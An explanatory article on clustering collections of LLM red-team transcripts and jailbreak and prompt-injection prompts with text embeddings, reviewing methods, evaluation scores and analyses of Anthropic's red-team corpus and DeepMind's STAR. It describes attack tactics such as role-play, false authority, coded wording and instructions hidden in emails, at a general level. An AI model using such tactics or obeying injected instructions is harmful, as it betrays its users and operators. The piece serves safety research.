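# Clustering Red-Team Transcripts and Jailbreak Prompts with Text Embeddings

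## How a collection of attacks is turned into clusters

Researchers use clustering to find out what kinds of attack on language models a large collection contains. An encoder, which is a kind of language model, turns each text into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the text. Texts that are similar by the encoder's measure get vectors that are close together. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of nearby vectors, and people read samples from each group and name it. These named groups are called attack families.

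The texts take several forms. A red-team transcript is a recorded conversation in which someone tries to make a model produce harmful output. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a model answer a request that its safety training would make it refuse. Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a model has been given by an application or its user, such as a line hidden in an email that an AI assistant will later summarise. A text can be both a jailbreak and an injection, but some are only one of the two. Text that makes a translation tool write computer code is only an injection, because it breaks the application's rules and no others. A jailbreak sent to a model with no other instructions is not an injection, because there are no instructions for it to override.

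Collections also differ in where they come from. Some contain crowdsourced transcripts, which companies and universities obtain by paying or inviting people to attack a model. Others contain prompts that researchers gathered from online forums and chat servers, where users post jailbreaks and copy and alter one another's. Still others come from automated search, in which a program writes an attack, tries it on a model, scores the answer and changes the wording, often thousands of times. Competition entries are written by people, like crowdsourced transcripts, but many are small revisions of the same failed attempt, like the output of automated search.

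One reason to cluster these texts is that there are too many to read. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of knowledge on prompt injection, merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. At half a minute each, one person would need about 3,700 hours to read them, or roughly two working years. Existing labels don't help much either, because none of the more than twenty datasets that Damianakis and Psounis surveyed used a standard set of attack categories. The labels ranged from an attack/no-attack flag to free-form descriptions of technique. A researcher could still use a classifier to sort the attacks into a fixed list of categories, but clustering can find groups that nobody had thought to list.

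The drawback is that the researcher no longer controls what "similar" means, and for attacks it has at least two sensible meanings. The topic of an attack is what it asks for, such as drugs, fraud or hate speech. The tactic is how it asks, such as through role-play, a false claim of authority or coded wording. A role-play that asks for drug recipes could reasonably be placed near a coded question about drugs, which shares its topic, or near a role-play about credit-card fraud, which shares its tactic. Damianakis and Psounis organise their taxonomy by what they call construction, which is close to tactic, reasoning that an attacker can change the topic and much of the wording and still use the same construction.

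### From records to distinct texts

The pipeline starts with a file of records (conversations, posts or logged attempts), ideally labeled with the date, author, target model and whether the attack worked. Someone first has to decide which part of a record counts as one text, and that decision strongly affects the resulting clusters.

If only the bare request is embedded, the text around it is lost and the clusters will almost certainly be topics. The full prompt keeps both topic and tactic, and whichever takes up more of the wording is likely to dominate the vector. A 600-word role-play that ends with a ten-word request will therefore probably land among other role-plays. A whole dialogue also preserves the order in which an attacker built up to the request, but many encoders read only a fixed length of text and drop the rest, so a long conversation may be represented only by its opening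 turns. An extracted tactic is a short description of how the attack works, written beforehand by a person or another language model. It leaves out most of the topic, but the clusters may then reflect the habits of whoever wrote the descriptions.

Damianakis and Psounis use the single attack instruction as their unit and, where the text allows it, separate a reusable template from its payload, the words that state the request. This handles the simplest mixture but not attacks that combine several tactics, which are the usual case in their labelled sample. Most clustering methods put each text in only one group, so a prompt that combines role-play with coded wording must be assigned to a single group.

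This step produces a list of texts, each with a pointer back to its record. The next step removes repeats, because clustering doesn't distinguish a popular attack from a common kind of attack. Five hundred pastes of one template form a dense clump of vectors that looks like a family of attacks. Removing exact duplicates, as Damianakis and Psounis did, is the minimum, but it misses copies in which only a name has changed.

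In *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) deduplicated tweets from volunteers who were identifying participants in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They first dropped retweets, which cut 321,662 tweets to 25,324. They then removed usernames and hashtags and reduced words to their dictionary forms before deleting duplicates, so tweets that differed only in those details were treated as duplicates. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to blank out the payload and compare the templates. A careful analyst also records the number of copies in a separate column, since it is worth knowing how often an attack circulated.

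### From texts to vectors

The encoder takes in each text and puts out a vector, typically of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The usual measure of how alike two texts are is the cosine similarity of their vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many pipelines first scale every vector to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors is then $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so straight-line distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically.

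Which texts an encoder places close together depends on how it was trained. The widely used clustering pipeline *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) requires an encoder tuned on semantic similarity. This suits news articles, but Damianakis and Psounis warn that a generic sentence encoder captures an attack's meaning (its topic and payload), which need not correspond to how the attack is built. They also test whether an encoder with suitable instructions does better.

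Many pipelines then reduce the number of dimensions. The standard reason, which Grootendorst gives, is that as dimensions increase, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest, so the difference between near and far points means little. The common tool is UMAP, which shortens the vectors, sometimes to only two entries so they can be plotted on a map.

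UMAP, as McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe it, works in two phases. It first links every point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link from point $x_i$ to a neighbour $x_j$ the weight

$$w(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\max(0,\;d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour and UMAP picks $\sigma_i$ so that the weights around each point add up to $\log_2 k$. It then lays the points out in the smaller space, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly sampled others apart until the layout settles. The setting that matters most is the number of neighbours. Small values preserve fine detail and lose the overall picture, and large values do the reverse. A second setting, the minimum distance between points, is in the inventors' view "essentially aesthetic".

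UMAP can distort data in two ways that affect clustering. When McInnes and colleagues ran it on points drawn uniformly from a cube, which have no real groups, low neighbour counts produced spurious structure. UMAP also uses $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ to give every point its own distance scale, so crowded and sparse regions look more alike in the output than they were in the original data, which can cause problems for density-based clustering. Its random sampling is also one source of the variation between runs measured in a later section.

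### Methods of grouping

The clustering step takes in vectors, reduced or not, and puts out a cluster number for each text.

k-means is the oldest of the common choices. It starts from $k$ centres, assigns every text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until nothing changes. The number $k$ is the setting that matters, and the analyst has to supply it. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, add two more complaints: k-means implicitly assumes round, bell-shaped clusters, and it assigns every point to some cluster, including points that belong nowhere. In a collection of attacks that last habit buries the oddities. A one-off trick ends up inside whichever family happens to be closest.

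Ward agglomeration starts with every text as its own cluster. At each step, it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between texts and their cluster averages. The result is a tree in which broad families split into narrower ones, and the important setting is the height at which the analyst cuts it. The method is hard to scale because a straightforward implementation compares every pair of texts, and 444,498 texts make about 99 billion pairs.

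HDBSCAN looks for dense regions instead. McInnes and Healy, who built a faster version of an algorithm by Campello and colleagues, begin with the core distance $\kappa(x)$, the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is large where points are sparse. They then redefine the distance between two points as

$$d_{\text{mreach}}(x,y)=\max\{\kappa(x),\;\kappa(y),\;d(x,y)\}$$

so that points in thin regions move away from everything else. Linking points in order of this distance gives a tree of clusters inside clusters. The algorithm walks down the tree and ignores any split that would produce a group smaller than a minimum cluster size. From what remains it picks the non-overlapping clusters that persist over the widest range of densities, counting each member. Texts outside them are noise. The number of clusters comes out of the data, but only given the minimum cluster size,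 the setting that matters most here: if it is 50, a tactic with 49 examples cannot appear as a family, however distinctive it is.

Graph community detection uses links between texts instead of positions in a space. The analyst treats each text as a node and links two texts when their similarity passes a threshold, then searches for communities, which are sets of nodes with many links inside and few leading out. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method now known as Louvain. It moves nodes between communities whenever that raises modularity, the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share that random linking would put there. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. Blondel and colleagues ran it on a web graph of 118 million nodes, so size is no obstacle for attack collections.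 With texts, the analyst constructs the links, so the similarity threshold is the crucial setting. A low threshold merges everything, while a high one leaves most texts unlinked. A 2023 retrospective with the same title notes that people often treat modularity optimisation as synonymous with community detection despite its limitations.

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) uses no embeddings and predates the popularity of embedding methods for text. It treats a text as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and models it as a mixture of "topics", each a list of words with probabilities. A topic can be any recurring vocabulary, so it may correspond to a tactic as easily as a subject. The analyst has to choose the number of topics beforehand. An advantage over the other methods is that an attack can belong 60% to one group and 40% to another. The disadvantage is that LDA has no basis for connecting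 two role-plays that share no vocabulary. In Grootendorst's tests on 16,309 news articles, LDA scored 0.058 and BERTopic 0.166 on topic coherence, a measure from −1 to 1 of how strongly a group's top words go together. He describes such scores as only an indication, because the underlying judgement is subjective.

### Names and checks

A cluster number tells nobody anything, so the next step takes in the clusters and puts out labels. BERTopic, which chains together embeddings, UMAP and HDBSCAN, labels a cluster with its most distinctive words. It joins all the texts of a cluster into one long document and scores each term $t$ in cluster $c$ as

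$$W_{t,c}=\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\cdot\log\!\left(1+\frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is how often the term occurs in the cluster, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ how often it occurs in all clusters together, and $A$ the average number of words per cluster. Suppose clusters average 10,000 words. If "pretend" occurs 40 times in one cluster and 50 times overall, it scores about 212 there with natural logarithms. "Please", with 60 occurrences in the cluster and 5,000 overall, scores about 66. The rarer word wins because it is concentrated in one place.

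Word-based labels suit topics better than tactics, because drugs and fraud have their own vocabularies, while a false claim of authority can use almost any words. Grootendorst notes that the labels ignore context even though the embeddings use it, and that the words in a label are often redundant. A language model can instead name each cluster from a sample of its texts. These names are easier to read, but they also sound more definite, even when the texts don't belong under a single name.

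The last step is therefore for people to read the clusters. Yu and colleagues read at least 100 tweets for the clusters they presented. They found that several of the 119 clusters BERTopic produced were differently phrased versions of nearly the same appeal to the public to identify a suspect. They could not have learned this from the cluster numbers. Someone reading attack clusters has to merge those that differ only in wording, and also split those that mix different attacks. Reading a sample of the noise is just as useful, since it may well contain new or rare tactics. The result is a list of attack families with sizes and examples, and each entry should state whether its members share a topic or a tactic.

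### Scores for a grouping

Analysts can find bad clusters one at a time by reading the texts in them. To evaluate a whole grouping, they use scores based either on the distances between its texts or on a comparison with a second grouping.

The silhouette judges by distance. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed it as a graphical aid that shows which objects lie well within their cluster and which fall somewhere between clusters. For a text $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other texts in its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the texts of the nearest other cluster. Then

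$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the silhouette of the grouping is the average over all texts. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, 0 means that texts sit on the borders, and negative values mean that many are closer to another cluster than to their own. Analysts often try several numbers of clusters and keep the one with the highest silhouette, a procedure that McInnes and Healy describe as often subjective and hard to apply. It also makes a difference whether the distances come from the original embeddings or from the UMAP layout, where the algorithm has already pulled neighbours together.

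The Rand index measures how well two groupings of the same texts match, such as a clustering and a set of human labels. It is the share of all pairs of texts on which the groupings agree, either by putting both texts together or by keeping them apart. Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs by chance. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) generated 10,000 random groupings for each number of clusters and compared them with a fixed "true" one. The average Rand index rose with the number of clusters, so a random grouping could score higher just by having more of them.

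The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes this luck. Let $M$ be the number of pairs, $T$ the number that both groupings put together, and $P$ and $Q$ the numbers that the first and the second grouping put together. If one shuffles the texts while keeping all cluster sizes fixed, the expected value of $T$ is $PQ/M$, and

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{T-PQ/M}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-PQ/M}$$

The score is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for chance-level agreement. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes that it is negative when two groupings agree less than shuffled ones would on average.

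Adjusted mutual information (AMI), introduced by Vinh and colleagues, measures how much knowing a text's cluster in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in the other. It subtracts the average reduction for shuffled groupings with the same cluster sizes, then rescales the result so that identical groupings score 1. Like ARI, it averages 0 for shuffled groupings, but it weighs clusters differently. ARI counts pairs of texts, and the number of pairs in a cluster grows with the square of its size. *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2022) shows that when cluster sizes are unequal, ARI mostly reflects agreement on the large clusters. In the paper's example of 336 proteins, the largest class holds 43% of the proteins and 67% of the within-class pairs.

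Attack collections are often far more lopsided than that. Suppose 1,000 of 1,400 prompts belong to one popular family and the other 400 to twenty families of 20 each. A clustering that isolates the popular family perfectly but puts all the other prompts in a single cluster has an ARI of 0.84, which looks excellent even though the clustering fails to separate twenty of the twenty-one families. Its AMI, in the form that Vinh and colleagues first give, is about 0.64. That is still high, but it reflects the failure better because AMI weights a family roughly by its share of texts rather than its share of pairs. *FastAMI* (2023) recommends ARI when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unequal and some are small. Exact AMI is slow to compute on large collections with many small clusters, so the paper offers an estimate from random samples.

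Scoring HDBSCAN's noise points as one big cluster adds a further imbalance. Clustering in microscopy has the same problem with background points, and *Enhanced Spatial Clustering of Single-Molecule Localizations with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that ARI there depends largely on the split between clustered points and background. AMI only partly fixed this. It fell from 0.70 to 0.67 between a better and a worse method, while a version of ARI that weights all clusters equally fell from 0.67 to 0.47. Reporting the share of noise separately is a sensible precaution with either ARI or AMI.

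### Eight prompts and two correct groupings

None of these scores can tell an analyst whether to group by topic or by tactic, and a very small collection is enough to see why. Let eight prompts cover two topics, drugs and fraud, and two tactics, role-play and coded wording, with two prompts for each combination. Grouping by topic gives two clusters of four. So does grouping by tactic. Both are entirely correct. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, which divide as follows:

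| | Same tactic | Different tactic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Different topic | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 28 |

The two groupings agree on the 4 pairs that both put together and the 8 that both keep apart, so the Rand index is 12/28, or 0.43. For ARI, $T=4$, $P=Q=12$ and $M=28$, and the expected value of $T$ is $12\times12/28$, about 5.14:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{4-5.14}{12-5.14}\approx-0.17$$

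AMI is also negative, at about −0.13. Shuffling the tactic labels at random would produce the same table in 36 cases out of 70, so a perfect grouping by tactic looks no better than a random one when scored against the topic labels. A clustering that separates all four combinations of topic and tactic, arguably the most informative result available, gets an ARI of only 0.36 against either set of labels. A low score against one set of labels may therefore mean that the clusters are poor, or that they follow something the labels leave out.

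The silhouette doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on where the encoder places the prompts. Suppose the four combinations are at the corners of a rectangle, with both prompts of each combination at the same point, and changing the topic moves a prompt twice as far as changing the tactic. Grouping by topic then has a silhouette of 0.69, and grouping by tactic has 0.18. If the encoder instead moves a prompt twice as far for a change of tactic, the two values are swapped.

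## Crowdworker red-team transcripts

In August 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 red-team transcripts. Its researchers mapped the attacks, and two other teams later clustered all or part of the collection. The three analyses used different encoders and grouping methods, but all of them embedded whole dialogues, including the model's replies. Comparing them gives some idea of which groups come from the attacks and which from the method.

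### How Anthropic collected the attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to "make the AI behave badly" between November 2021 and June 2022. The instructions gave workers a short list of example topics and asked them to keep to one topic per conversation, but otherwise let them decide what to try. After each message, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

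Workers didn't know which of twelve models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes and four types: a plain language model, a model prompted with examples of helpful and harmless conversation, a model that wrote sixteen replies and showed only the two least harmful, and a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The last two types relied on a preference model, which Anthropic had trained on the workers' choices to score each reply for harmlessness. Training the preference model required a lot of data from one source, so nearly half of the transcripts (17,739) are attacks on the largest prompted model.

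About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks in the collection. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some found a template they could reuse indefinitely. They asked for an insult that was aimed at some group and began with a given letter, then changed the group and the letter. Copies of a template can look like a common kind of attack. The public data include an anonymous number for each worker, so an analyst could count how many people wrote the attacks in a cluster, but none of the three analyses reports such a count.

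### A map with clusters drawn by hand

To get an overview of the transcripts, Ganguli and colleagues ran each one through the largest prompted model, averaged the model's internal vectors at the 48th layer over all tokens (words or pieces of words), and reduced the result to two dimensions with UMAP. They then read attacks from different parts of the map and, without using a clustering algorithm, drew ellipses around areas that seemed to share a theme.

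Anthropic's two-page summary memo, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reproduces the map with 26 labels, one of which ("violence") appears twice. Nearly all are topics, such as theft, piracy, animal abuse, making and smuggling drugs, racist language and misinformation. The clear exception is "offensive terms starting with given letter", which is defined by the form of the request and matches the template that workers were mass-producing.

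The colour of each point shows how successful the worker thought the attack had been. Requests for advice on violence looked more successful than attempts to elicit offensive language, and Anthropic adds that misinformation attacks did better than piracy attacks. Neither comparison comes with success rates per cluster, and the ratings behind them are not very reliable. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the transcripts, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 for the five-point scale with the original worker included, 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and 0.55 among the reviewers alone. Because so few people wrote most of the attacks, one worker's generous ratings could make the attacks in a whole region of the map look more successful.

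The reviewers also tagged the 1,000 transcripts, each choosing up to two of twenty topics per transcript. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating) and bullying. Of these, non-violent unethical behaviour had the highest attack success rate, possibly because such requests are subtler. The tag "Other" was also common, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that no fixed list is likely to cover everything.

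The team saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Colleagues at the company had found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' data contained no such attacks either. The corpus is mostly a record of what people in 2022 thought an AI shouldn't talk about. Because it lacks these role-play attacks, now one of the best-known jailbreak tactics, clustering it is a poor way to study tactics, whichever algorithm is used.

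### From 38 topics to five hazard categories

Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, examined whether the preference model treats all kinds of harm as equally bad. This required a hazard category for every transcript, but only 742 transcripts in the public data, about 1.9% of the corpus (the paper prints 0.02%), had human tags. So they clustered the transcripts first and then assigned categories to the clusters.

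Harandizadeh and colleagues clustered all 38,961 transcripts with BERTopic. They embedded the transcripts with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence encoder, reduced the embeddings to five dimensions using UMAP with 15 neighbours, and used HDBSCAN to find clusters of at least 150 transcripts. This produced 38 topics containing 27,596 transcripts and left the other 11,365 (29%) as outliers. BERTopic assigns each text to a single topic, which they point out suits this corpus because the crowdworkers were told to stick to one topic per transcript.

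The largest topics were racism (3,484 transcripts), theft (3,135) and sex (2,877). The smallest, stabbing, had 152, barely above the minimum cluster size, so that setting may well have excluded smaller families. Topic 35, with 172 transcripts, is the insult template again. It is encouraging that a different encoder and an actual clustering algorithm recovered it, but its transcripts are grouped by form, while almost all the others are grouped by subject.

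Getting from topics to hazard categories took several steps, the first two of them by hand. The target was the taxonomy of Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline, which sorts risks into five broad categories. The team first matched each BERTopic topic to a red-team tag, taken either from the reviewers' list or from the labels on Anthropic's hand-drawn map. They then matched each tag to a narrow Do-Not-Answer category, and the taxonomy supplied the broad one. The topic with the keywords "drugs" and "cocaine", for instance, became "making & smuggling drugs", then "Illegal Drugs and Substances", and finally "Malicious Uses". The paper lists every topic with its size, so one can work out what each broad category contains:

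| Category | Topics | Transcripts | Share with the top success rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 20 | 12,397 | 28% |
| Discrimination and hateful content | 12 | 9,907 | 21% |
| Information hazards | 1 | 1,713 | 18% |
| Human–chatbot interaction harms | 1 | 2,463 | 12%, with misinformation |
| Misinformation harms | 4 | 1,116 | 12%, with human–chatbot harms |
| Outliers | none | 11,365 | 22% |

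These counts don't quite match the published mapping, which puts the suicide topic (311 transcripts) under human–chatbot harms and the abortion topic (239) under misinformation. The total for malicious uses adds up only if both topics were counted there instead. The discrepancy is small relative to the 12,397 transcripts, but it shows how easy it is to make mistakes when mapping topics by hand. Readers can catch it only because the team published every table.

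Workers gave the top rating to 22% of outliers and 23% of clustered transcripts, and the outlier share was between 28% and 30% for every type of model. This means the outliers weren't simply failed attacks.

### The check against human tags

Harandizadeh and colleagues tested the mapping on the tagged transcripts. They converted each transcript's first tag into a broad category, using the same table they had used for the topics, and computed kappa separately for each category. Agreement was high for malicious uses, discrimination and information hazards, but poor for misinformation and human–chatbot harms, so they dropped those last two categories and continued with 24,017 transcripts.

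The same table translates both topics and tags into categories, so a questionable entry affects both alike and can't lower the agreement score. The high agreement therefore shows that clusters and reviewers broadly agree on what a transcript is about, but not that the category suits that subject. The sample for information hazards must also have been small. If that topic was about as common among the tagged transcripts as in the whole corpus, only about thirty of the 742 belonged to it.

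Judging from the tables, the two failures seem to have different causes. Misinformation is defined by whether a statement is false, but the encoder groups texts by subject. The misinformation category's four topics, which concern Donald Trump, COVID-19, companies and the war in Ukraine, share little vocabulary, and the category's points were scattered on the map.

The human–chatbot category consisted of a single topic that matched no red-team tag. Its keywords included "assistant sorry", "assistant sure" and "robot". BERTopic treated the speaker labels "Human" and "Assistant" as ordinary words, so they appear in the keywords of most topics, and this topic had hardly any other keywords. The group apparently formed around how the assistant talked. The team assigned it directly to the narrow category of treating a chatbot as a human. But in their table, self-harm is the only red-team tag that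 maps to the broad human–chatbot category, so the check compared transcripts full of apologies and chat about robots with transcripts about self-harm. Harandizadeh and colleagues suggest that the tagging may have been imprecise or the clustering inaccurate, but the mapping alone would have been enough to produce poor agreement.

### Are information hazards less harmful?

The team compared the three remaining categories by the lowest harmlessness score in each transcript. They included only attacks with the top success rating because the scores also depend on the type of model, and they expected model type to matter less once an attack had worked. Information hazards scored as less harmful than the other two categories, but their average is more uncertain because it is based on only 309 transcripts.

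The mix of models doesn't explain the result. Plain and prompted models, whose replies tend to get worse scores, account for 84% of the information-hazard transcripts and about 68% of those in each of the other categories. If anything, this should have made information hazards look more harmful. (Figures for the top-rated attacks alone could differ.)

A second test used a regression model trained to predict harmlessness scores from transcript embeddings. On 667 Do-Not-Answer prompts, it again gave information hazards the mildest scores. This extends the finding to new prompts but isn't independent evidence, because the regression model learned from the same preference model's scores.

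In this corpus, "information hazards" is a single topic made up of requests for home addresses, phone numbers and similar details. Ganguli and colleagues checked some of the addresses that the models produced and found that they were invented, so a mild score for such an address may be reasonable. Before releasing the data, they also removed transcripts that matched a search pattern for personal information. The pattern would tend to catch conversations in which a model printed a realistic address, so the public corpus may lack the worst cases. The claim that this preference model scored the remaining address requests more leniently seems well supported, but extending it to leaks of private information in general would need other data.

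Harandizadeh and colleagues also tested the 667 prompts on five chatbots in September 2023. GPT-4 gave "don't know" answers to 77% of the information-hazard prompts, whereas the chatbots mostly refused or contradicted prompts from the other two categories. Those models are long out of date, and the GPT-4 answers could reflect either lenient handling of privacy or a lack of the requested data.

### STAR and three other sources

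*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more structured form of red teaming at Google DeepMind and compared its output with earlier efforts, including this corpus. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 dialogues with one of the company's models. A program wrote the instructions for each dialogue by filling in up to five blanks: the rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red-teamer's choice and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The group could be a race, a gender or a combination of the two.

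Weidinger and colleagues compared dialogues from four sources: STAR, Anthropic's corpus, a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where players attacked eight companies' models, and real conversations from 2023 that users had flagged because a model had behaved badly. They sampled at most 4,000 dialogues from each source, embedded them with Gecko, a Google encoder, and reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP (5 neighbours). They then applied Ward agglomeration to the two-dimensional vectors and cut the tree at 20 clusters so that people could inspect them all. They fixed these settings in advance to avoid picking a flattering result. Two reviewers labelled each cluster independently. They disagreed on clusters 4 and 13, so a third reviewer examined those before the group settled on labels.

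Twelve of the twenty clusters are enough to show how the sources divide:

| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| 3: creative writing, sexually explicit | 613 | 74 | 65 | 152 |
| 0: crime, malicious use | 564 | 277 | 126 | 54 |
| 2: gender and race bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| 16: racism | 75 | 80 | 645 | 54 |
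| 8: medical, wellness | 139 | 147 | 564 | 124 |
| 4: refusal, AI training | 128 | 682 | 35 | 347 |
| 14: personal and financial data | 122 | 494 | 7 | 24 |
| 7: account passwords and security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| 1: advice, recommendation | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| 12: image analysis, software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| 13: unable to respond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 168 |
| All twenty clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

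A dialogue's cluster makes its source much easier to guess. Naming the most common source in the dialogue's cluster would be right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for always naming the largest source overall.

This partly reflects a real difference in subject. STAR's instructions pushed people towards stereotypes about race and gender, so most of its dialogues are about those. But clusters 4 and 13, which the reviewers had trouble labelling, are about what the model did. Together they hold 1,362 dialogues, 9% of the total. A refusal to explain a crime and a refusal to discuss how the model was trained can end up in the same cluster because the apologies are similar, even when the attacks are unrelated.

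Replies can also separate sources in less obvious ways. Each source used different models, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the models' styles may have influenced the embeddings. Dialogue length may also have influenced them, since STAR dialogues averaged 16 turns, while most of Anthropic's had at most four. We can't tell from the table how much of that 66% would remain if one embedded only the attackers' words.

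*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) applies BERTopic to simulated scam dialogues, with all of the attacker's turns in one document and all of the defender's in another, and models the two roles separately. An apology from the defender therefore can't cause two attacks to be grouped together. The study used the same UMAP settings as Harandizadeh and colleagues but set the minimum cluster size at 20 for its English texts, so it could also find much smaller groups.

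Another option is to replace the dialogue with a description. *MapExplorer* (2024), a system that generates new text from points on a two-dimensional map, used GPT-4o to summarise the strategy behind each dialogue in a set of human red-teaming conversations, apparently this same corpus. The summaries, at most three sentences long, omit most of the model's wording but keep the topic, because GPT-4o also had to state the context and the possible harm.

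Removing the replies probably wouldn't solve everything, since a comparison of prompts alone showed a similar pattern. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) pooled prompts from five safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, and ran k-means on a UMAP layout, producing six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.47. Prompts from different sources again concentrated in different regions, with GretelAI leaning towards privacy and WildGuardMix towards self-harm. These two sets also have by far the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. Bennion and colleagues flag this difference as a possible confound, so even prompts on their own may partly sort by how a team collected them.

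### One corpus, three descriptions

All three analyses found groups for drugs, sexual content, hate, crime and personal information in Anthropic's transcripts. The agreement is less independent than it looks, since Harandizadeh and colleagues named their topics partly with the labels on Anthropic's map. Still, HDBSCAN had formed those topics before anyone named them. The sizes of the groups vary more than their subjects:

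| | Ganguli and colleagues | Harandizadeh and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from the corpus | 38,961 | 38,961 | 3,767 |
| Encoder | largest prompted model, layer 48 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Gecko |
| UMAP dimensions | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Grouping | ellipses drawn by hand | HDBSCAN | Ward |
| Groups | 26 labels | 38 | 20, shared with three other sources |
| Personal information | 916 (2.4%) | 1,713 (4.4%) | 122 (3.2%) |
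| Refusals and talk about AI | no group | 2,463 (6.3%) | 129 (3.4%) |

The largest estimate for personal information is nearly twice the smallest, partly because the hand-drawn map has a separate area for doxxing (publishing someone's private details), which the other two analyses don't distinguish. The estimates for drugs and explosives are closer, at 8.8% of the transcripts that BERTopic assigned to a topic and 9.2% of the Anthropic dialogues in STAR's clustering.

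The two analyses differ most on racism, which was BERTopic's largest topic, while STAR's "racism" cluster contains only 75 of Anthropic's dialogues, or 2%. The attacks can't have changed, so the difference must come from how they were grouped. Another STAR cluster, labelled "demographic hate", contains 346 of the dialogues, and the many conversations about race in STAR's own data probably shifted the boundaries between such clusters. Because a cluster's size in a pooled analysis depends on what else is in the pool, STAR's table isn't a reliable profile of Anthropic's corpus.

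The refusal group is perhaps the most useful disagreement between the hand-drawn map and the two algorithms. Both algorithms produced a group of refusals, but no label on the map mentions them. People looking for kinds of attack will tend to ignore refusals, whereas an algorithm groups texts by similarity alone. The corpus has since gone into other collections, including the AttaQ dataset, and anyone who clusters it again with the replies left in should expect another refusal group.

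### Does STAR cover more ground?

Weidinger and colleagues developed their instructions to cover possible failures more completely and evenly. Their paper is inconsistent about whether they succeeded. In the results, they point to STAR's coverage and "low clustering" compared with the other efforts, but the caption of the map they refer to describes STAR's coverage and clustering as similar to those of the other efforts. Both judgements come from looking at the map.

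The table of clusters allows a rough check of how varied each source is. Two dialogues drawn at random from the same source share a cluster 14% of the time for STAR, 12% for Anthropic and 10% for DEF CON. A higher figure means more concentration, so STAR is the least spread out of the three red-teaming efforts. The three largest clusters show the same order, holding 56% of STAR's dialogues, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Refusals do not explain DEF CON's greater spread, because its figure stays at 10% without cluster 4. However, the check depends on where the algorithm drew its boundaries. With finer clusters, STAR's many combinations of race and gender might count as separate groups, and it would look more varied.

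The case for STAR's method is better within the area it targeted. Attacks were spread fairly evenly over the race and gender groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, for whom the team couldn't recruit enough participants. Open-ended instructions would probably not have produced that spread. But participants were told to cover these groups, and the clusters confirm that they followed the instructions. Three clusters on gender, race and demographic hate hold 51% of STAR's dialogues. In their conclusion, Weidinger and colleagues make the more careful claim that the method gives more deliberate control over the target area without making the dialogues more clustered. The claim about control holds up, but the figures above make the claim about clustering doubtful.

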